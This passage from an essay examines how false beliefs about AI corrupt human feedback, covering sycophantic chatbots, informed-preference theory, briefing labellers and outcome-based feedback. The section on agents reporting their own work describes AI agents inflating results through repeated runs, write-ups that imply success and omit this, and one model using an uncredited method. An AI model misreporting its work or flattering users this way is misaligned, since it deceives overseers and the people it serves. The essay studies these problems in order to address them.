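A thumbs-up also rates a whole conversation, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings would probably have been lower.

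The false beliefs in this study are mostly about the world, such as that the neighbours are part of a conspiracy, but some seem to rest on a false belief about Claude. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. The next most common way was *false precision*, giving exact-sounding answers about things that nobody could know. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. A user who accepts Claude's verdict on her partner's hidden motives overestimates what it can tell from her side of the story. In one group of conversations about persecution, users treated each confirmation from Claude as proof, which makes sense only if they thought its agreement was independent evidence.

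These descriptions come from summaries that a language model wrote, which were not always faithful to the conversations. The study's closest measure of beliefs about the AI is whether users treated Claude as an authority, with remarks such as "you know better than me". Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude this way. But they were also more common when users were emotionally attached to Claude, and attachment can make an answer welcome whether or not the user trusts it. Sharma and colleagues don't report how ratings differed between users who did and did not treat Claude as an authority, which would be better evidence of whether misplaced trust leads to approval.

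They did test whether a reward model would pass the users' preference on to a new system. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model to select the one it scored highest from larger and larger samples. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and using it did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. So careful training can remove most of the bias in raw ratings, but this reward model did little to select against disempowering answers.

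Risky conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because people send fewer complaints about plain failures as models improve. If so, a company that trains on ratings will get a growing share of them from the conversations where approval is hardest to interpret.

### Agents that report on their own work

Chatbot users can at least read everything the chatbot wrote to them. When an agent works alone for hours, people often depend on its own report of what it did, and that report can create the false belief.

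*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Adjusted for the extra training time it needed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models' write-ups implied success.

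The agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve centered on the baseline, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above it. In its notes, Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on the human one, which it appeared to remember from its training data, and did not credit it.

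Much of this was misleading by omission, like the log that showed no error in the hidden installation example. Owen and Bye found out because researchers checked the results and read the agents' transcripts. Someone with only the write-up would probably have overrated the work, even without the influence of flattery or short-term pleasure.

The test doesn't show how the agents came to write like this. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating deliberately or were confused, and nobody trained the models on readers' reactions to these write-ups. But if people rate such reports without checking them, they will favour the reports that overstate the most.

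### Flattery that depends on a false belief

This evidence makes it fairly clear that approval and benefit can diverge. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved because they held a false belief about what the AI had produced, and Williams and colleagues built such a belief into their booking task. For real users of ChatGPT and Claude, it is only an inference that false beliefs about the AI caused the divergence.

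Suppose a user shows a chatbot her plan for a café. The chatbot calls the plan outstanding, and she gives the response a thumbs-up. She may think the chatbot has assessed the plan honestly. She may know it praises almost everything and like the encouragement anyway. Or she may suspect the praise will lead her into a bad decision, but for now enjoy it too much to care. The rating is the same in each case, but a learner should infer from the first that she wants an honest assessment, and from the second that she wants to hear something kind.

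Flattery sometimes wins approval through a false belief, because praise often pleases people only while they think it is sincere. An experiment could measure how much of the approval depends on that belief. Researchers would give everyone the same praise, tell half of them that the chatbot praises 95 plans in 100 and the other half that it praises 10 in 100, and then ask for a rating. To make both statements true, they could use two chatbots that praise plans at these rates and include only people whose plans both had praised in the same words.

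If the first group gave far fewer thumbs-ups, much of the approval would depend on what people believe about the chatbot. If the ratings were the same, people would seem to like the praise for its own sake. The experiment wouldn't detect people who enjoy the praise now but are harmed by it later, because they might give a thumbs-up in either group. To find them, researchers would have to ask again after the café had been open for a while, and allow for good plans that fail anyway.

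## Correct the belief, work around it, or act on the wish

A user tells a chatbot that she has started taking painkillers again after two years without them. She wants advice and asks the chatbot to keep this secret. She thinks nobody else can read the conversation. But the company stores it, and its staff read roughly one conversation in a hundred after an automatic filter flags it.

Suppose the chatbot has correctly worked out what she believes. It could act on the wish as she put it and reply that it won't tell anyone, which may be true but leaves her thinking that nobody will read her words. It could work around the belief by guessing what she would want if she knew the truth and acting on that guess without saying why, for instance by avoiding questions that might identify her. Or it could tell her who might read the conversation and ask what she wants now. If she later gives the conversation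 a thumbs-up partly because it felt private, developers face a similar choice about whether to count this as approval of how the chatbot handled her secret.

### What she would want if she knew

Working around the belief makes sense if what counts is her *informed preference*, meaning what she would want without the relevant false beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for a person is what they themselves would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly asked which desires would survive if someone repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind.

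The philosopher Peter Railton added another step. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains his view that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her would want her *actual* self to want. In the painkiller case, a fully informed version of the user would already know how to stop, so she would have no reason to ask a chatbot and no secret to protect from its owners. But she might well want her actual self to ask for help, after learning who could read the question.

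*Informed preference* theories are appealing because they correct a person's factual beliefs while leaving her aims alone. They still have defenders, including Fumagalli (2025), who accepts in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that they face serious difficulties but thinks critics underrate the theories.

### A different judge, or several

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that the informed self has any authority over the actual one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that fully grasping every option might require emotional capacities the actual person lacks, and the informed self might then care about different things. Suppose the informed version of our user knows how bored the company's reviewers are and is no longer embarrassed about being read. It is not obvious why the actual user, who is still embarrassed, should defer to that version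 of herself.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist, as does Sobel (1994) in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. To compare a life of confiding in people with a life of keeping everything to herself, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. But living either life changes what a person notices and enjoys, so nobody could judge between them from both points of view at once. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends the informed self against Rosati, partly by arguing that a person's ideals are already part of her motivations.

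Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to *full* information and not to more modest corrections. This makes the AI's problem much easier, because the user only needs to know who can read her messages, not what every possible life is like.

Even one fact can produce more than one answer, though. David Velleman argued against Brandt that there are many ways to present the same facts vividly, and that a person's desires may depend on which one is used. The chatbot could tell the user that staff review a small share of conversations for safety, or that a stranger may read what she has just written. Both are true, but she might continue after hearing the first and stop after hearing the second.

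An AI may also attribute too much to the correction. Shemmer imagines a person whose informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. He thinks the actual person would have no good reason to convert too. Similarly, an AI might predict that the user, once informed, would decide that secrecy was cowardly and tell her sister everything. Even if the AI were right, knowing who reads her chats doesn't require that decision, so the prediction would be a poor reason to push her towards it now.

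### What the secrecy is for

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, asks the same question about AI. If someone wants to smoke only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, should an AI help him to smoke? The paper leaves this open, but its main argument is useful here. People want many things as a means to others, as when someone wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. The value she places on an outcome o is then

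$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that she thinks o makes to her prospects regarding another outcome xᵢ.

Let o be confiding in the chatbot. Suppose the advice and relief are worth 3 to her, a stranger reading the conversation is worth −20, and the chance of that happening is p. Confiding is then worth 3 − 20p, so she should do it if p is below 15%. She thinks p is 0 when it is really 1%, but confiding is still worth 2.8, so she is right to confide despite her false belief.

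Suppose the chatbot warns her that "staff may read this", and she concludes that they probably will. If she puts p at 50%, confiding seems worth −7, so she stops and gets no advice. The warning was true, but it made her belief less accurate and led her to the wrong choice by her own standards. A correction therefore needs to include how likely the event is.

If she only wants to keep the news from her sister, a stranger at the company seeing it does her no harm, and correcting her belief barely matters. But she might make the same request for secrecy if she wanted no one to know, so the system would need to ask her what she is worried about.

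Economists have two ways of handling such mistakes. One is to estimate the mistake and correct for it. Dandekar and colleagues cite Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who argued in 2008 that people make systematic mistakes, which their behaviour can reveal. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took the other approach, trying to say as little as possible about what goes on in people's heads. They rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

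Suppose the user confides when the page is headed "Private chat" and stays silent when it is headed "Staff may review this chat". Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither confiding nor silence above the other. They allow economists to leave out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options, but somebody has to decide which choices those were. Here the first heading is false, but the second may mislead her more even though it is true.

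### When the company decides who is mistaken

A system allowed to set aside wishes that rest on false beliefs can override people whenever it finds a false belief behind what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this worrying, because some combination of beliefs and biases can explain any behaviour as a failed attempt to pursue almost any goal.

Suppose another user asks the company to delete his chats because he wrongly believes it sells them. The company could ignore his request, reasoning that he would let it keep the chats if he knew the truth. It would then be deciding a dispute about its own conduct, using facts that only it can check, and it would benefit from the result. A company could likewise dismiss critical ratings by attributing them to misunderstandings of its product.

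What the chatbot tells people about privacy also affects how much they confide in it. It can reliably describe the company's rules only if its developers have included them in its training or instructions.

Shemmer proposes a minimal condition for respecting a person's autonomy, which is that one could in principle justify the advice to her or to someone she has good reason to trust. Advice that fails this test "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition." An independent auditor who can check what the company does with chats would help to meet the condition. But the condition is weak. A chatbot that silently avoided questions that might identify the user would probably meet it, because it could justify this to her afterwards, even though she never had the chance to choose.

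It doesn't follow that the chatbot should simply act on the wish. If it answers "I won't tell anyone" and she then describes her drug use, it has obtained her secret by leaving a false belief in place. So the argument from autonomy counts against exploiting her mistake as well as against overriding her silently. It doesn't count against telling her the truth and letting her decide.

How far she should trust a correction depends partly on who gains from it. A company that says its staff can read her chats risks losing the conversation, so the statement is more believable. Outside confirmation matters more when the company says it doesn't sell anyone's data, because it stands to keep the data if she believes the claim.

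### Telling her and asking again

Telling people the truth works only if they accept it. The main empirical claim of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) is that everyone responds to persuasive information by shifting their views in the same direction by about the same amount. If that holds for facts about AI, corrections should seldom backfire, but people who start with different beliefs will still end up with different beliefs. Some researchers are less optimistic because a correction can leave part of the original belief in place, and people who distrust the correction's source may take a denial as confirmation.

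A notice at the top of the page is not enough to inform someone. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with a health chatbot, a warning icon alone did not reduce people's trust in false answers. A chatbot could instead tell the user that staff read about one conversation in a hundred, ask how likely she now thinks it is that someone will read hers, and then ask whether she wants to continue. Her estimate also helps a system that infers her values to separate them from her beliefs.

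An assistant that asked about every possible misconception would be unbearable. The formula above suggests raising the subject only if the truth might change what the user does. For a user who would stop at a 15% risk, a 1% risk might not be worth an interruption if only the result mattered. But the system has to guess her threshold, and for something as sensitive as drug use it could easily guess wrong.

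There is little direct evidence on how well this works with AI. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests, for example, a program answered the questions in place of real users.

### Showing labellers what the AI really does

Labellers are easier to inform than ordinary users, because a developer can brief them before they start. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the AI's known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, but warn that some limits may take technical knowledge to understand. They also recommend alternating between training and collecting feedback, and showing labellers the current version of the AI each time. These demonstrations take few resources, since they only require running the AI. Their driving study suggests that a single video can change people's preferences, but it didn't test whether more accurate beliefs led to a better AI.

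Any method that can correct people's preferences can also manipulate them. Dandekar and colleagues count demonstrations as *truthful calibration* if they represent how the AI behaves, as unfiltered runs do. They count a selection that hides failures as manipulation. By this standard, at least one of the two videos in their study was unrepresentative, since one showed safe driving and the other a crash. Using an unrepresentative video is reasonable in an experiment on whether beliefs matter, but it would not be a fair way to brief labellers.

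The distinction rules out the most obvious abuse, but a representative sample can still mislead people, and a developer can use one to steer them.

Even a random sample can mislead labellers. Suppose a developer shows each labeller ten randomly chosen conversations and what happened to each. If staff read one conversation in a hundred, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten was read. Most labellers would conclude that chats are private, and would then favour a chatbot that promises to keep secrets. A labeller who did see one that was read would probably overestimate the risk. Small random samples are often unrepresentative, and Dandekar and colleagues describe a study by Kőszegi and Rabin which found that a small amount of unrepresentative data can bias preferences. For rare events, it is better to tell labellers the rate than to show them a small sample.

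The developer also has to decide what the sample should represent. Suppose staff read 1% of all conversations but 20% of those that mention drugs. For the user with the painkillers, confiding is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, so she should keep quiet. But a fair sample of all conversations would lead her to confide.

A developer can also steer labellers by choosing which of them to inform. Imagine an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Half its labellers think it succeeds 60% of the time and the other half think 95%, so their average estimate is 77.5%. If the developer shows representative runs only to the first half, and those labellers come to believe the true rate, the average rises to 87.5%. The labellers as a group then overrate the agent by 7.5 percentage points, where before they underrated it by 2.5, even though nobody saw a misleading sample.

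Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers the AI as it is now, but in their theory the ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best AI after training. Early in training, an agent may fail half the time at something it will later do reliably, and labellers who have watched those failures may teach it to avoid the task. Calibrating their beliefs would therefore have to include a forecast of how capable the AI will become. The developer has the best information for making that forecast, but also a motive to make it optimistic.

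So representative demonstrations are necessary but not sufficient. To leave less room for steering, a developer could decide in advance what to show and to whom, include people who overrate the AI, and measure participants' beliefs afterwards. It could also ask whether it would make the same correction if doing so were likely to lower its ratings.

### Teaching people how to judge

A developer can work around mistaken beliefs by asking for judgements that depend on them less. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare clips of a delivery game using one of two preference models. Ten people learned to use partial return (the rewards in the clip), ten learned to use regret (the shortfall from perfect play), and another ten formed a control group.

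Both kinds of teaching worked when people judged the game they had practised on (p < 0.01). In another experiment, people learned a model in the delivery game and then judged a different game, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Those who learned partial return still followed it more closely than untrained people, but teaching regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less to improve.

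Changing the question took less effort but was less reliable. People asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved slightly towards partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels leading to random places, a question designed to encourage one preference model significantly shifted people towards another.

This research did not test people with false beliefs, since all the participants had learned the rules. It is still relevant to such people because someone who judges by partial return doesn't have to predict what the AI will do next, so a false prediction can't affect her answer. Asking people to compare clips that end in the same place has a similar effect and requires no teaching.

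However, this approach also excludes true predictions. If a labeller judges only what the chatbot wrote, a false belief that chats are private will not influence her rating, but the rating also will not reflect how much she cares about privacy. Following the intended model does not guarantee a better reward function either. People who learned partial return followed it closely in the original game, yet the reward functions fitted to their choices led to good behaviour less often than those fitted to the control group's choices.

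### Asking after the outcome

People don't need to predict the result of an AI's advice if they can see it before they judge the advice. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had information on which products had the feature, but the customer had to ask for it. In standard training, simulated customers judged the advice as soon as they had decided what to buy. In the alternative, they judged it after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out that the television lacked the feature.

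The researchers then had 200 people shop with the finished chatbots. They scored the benefit to each person as −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest price for a suitable product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Benefit | Regret rate |
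|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only those ratings could not have known that one chatbot was making its customers worse off on average.

The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. In one of the training experiments with simulated customers, immediate feedback led to an average benefit of −0.71. Feedback after simulated outcomes raised this to 0.18 when a large model simulated them, and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own much smaller model did. *RLHS* argues that simulated outcomes help because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. For example, falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution can raise her hopes but doesn't change what she finds when she gets it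 home.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it has limits. Language models gave all the feedback used in training, and people only tested the results. The shop was also unusually simple, because one fact settled whether a purchase was a mistake and the customer learned that fact immediately.

For the user with a secret, the harm might come a year later or not at all. *RLHS* includes a bound on what a simulation misses if it stops N steps after the conversation. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is the discount factor, stopping changes the difference between two returns by at most

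$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, this is about 0.05. For someone who cares more about the distant future, with γ = 0.99 and the same N, it is about 60, so the simulation would have to run much longer to give a useful guarantee.

Who builds the simulation also matters. The chatbot can't gain by distorting outcomes it doesn't influence, but the company chooses the model that produces them. If that model assumes that nobody ever reads a chat, the user will see a reassuring future and approve of a promise the company can't keep. Her feedback after seeing the simulated outcome will then rest on the same false belief as before.

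### Matching the remedy to the mistake

These methods deal with different mistakes, so a developer first needs some idea of what people are wrong about:

| Mistaken belief | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| what the AI did | Show her a checked record or result before she judges. | Somebody has to do the checking. |
| what it can do or will do next | Show representative runs, or compare clips with the same ending. | Samples miss rare failures, and such clips reveal little about endings. |
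| what will follow from its advice | Ask for feedback after a real or simulated outcome. | Some outcomes come late, and the simulation may be biased. |
| whose interests it serves | Let an outsider confirm who pays for its recommendations. | She has little reason to take the company's word for it. |
| how it learns, or who sees her words | Tell her, with numbers, and ask again. | She may misunderstand the correction or ignore it. |

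Ratings that people have already given are harder to deal with. If our user gave her thumbs-up before she knew about the staff, an informed-preference theorist would want to know how she would rate the conversation now. A defender of autonomy would object if the company changed her rating without asking her. The company could tell a random sample of such users the truth and let them rate the same conversations again. If 30% withdrew their approval, the company would know roughly how much to discount the other users' ratings as a group, but not whose approval had depended on the false belief.

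The two views also conflict over whether to tell her. Suppose confiding helps her only because it feels completely private, and even an accurate warning about a 1% risk would end the conversation. A fully informed version of her might prefer that she stay ignorant, get the advice and accept the small risk. Railton's theory would then favour saying nothing, while respect for her autonomy requires telling her and accepting that she may go without help. The company gains when she confides in the AI and says nothing about the company's practices, which is a good reason not to let it make that decision for her.
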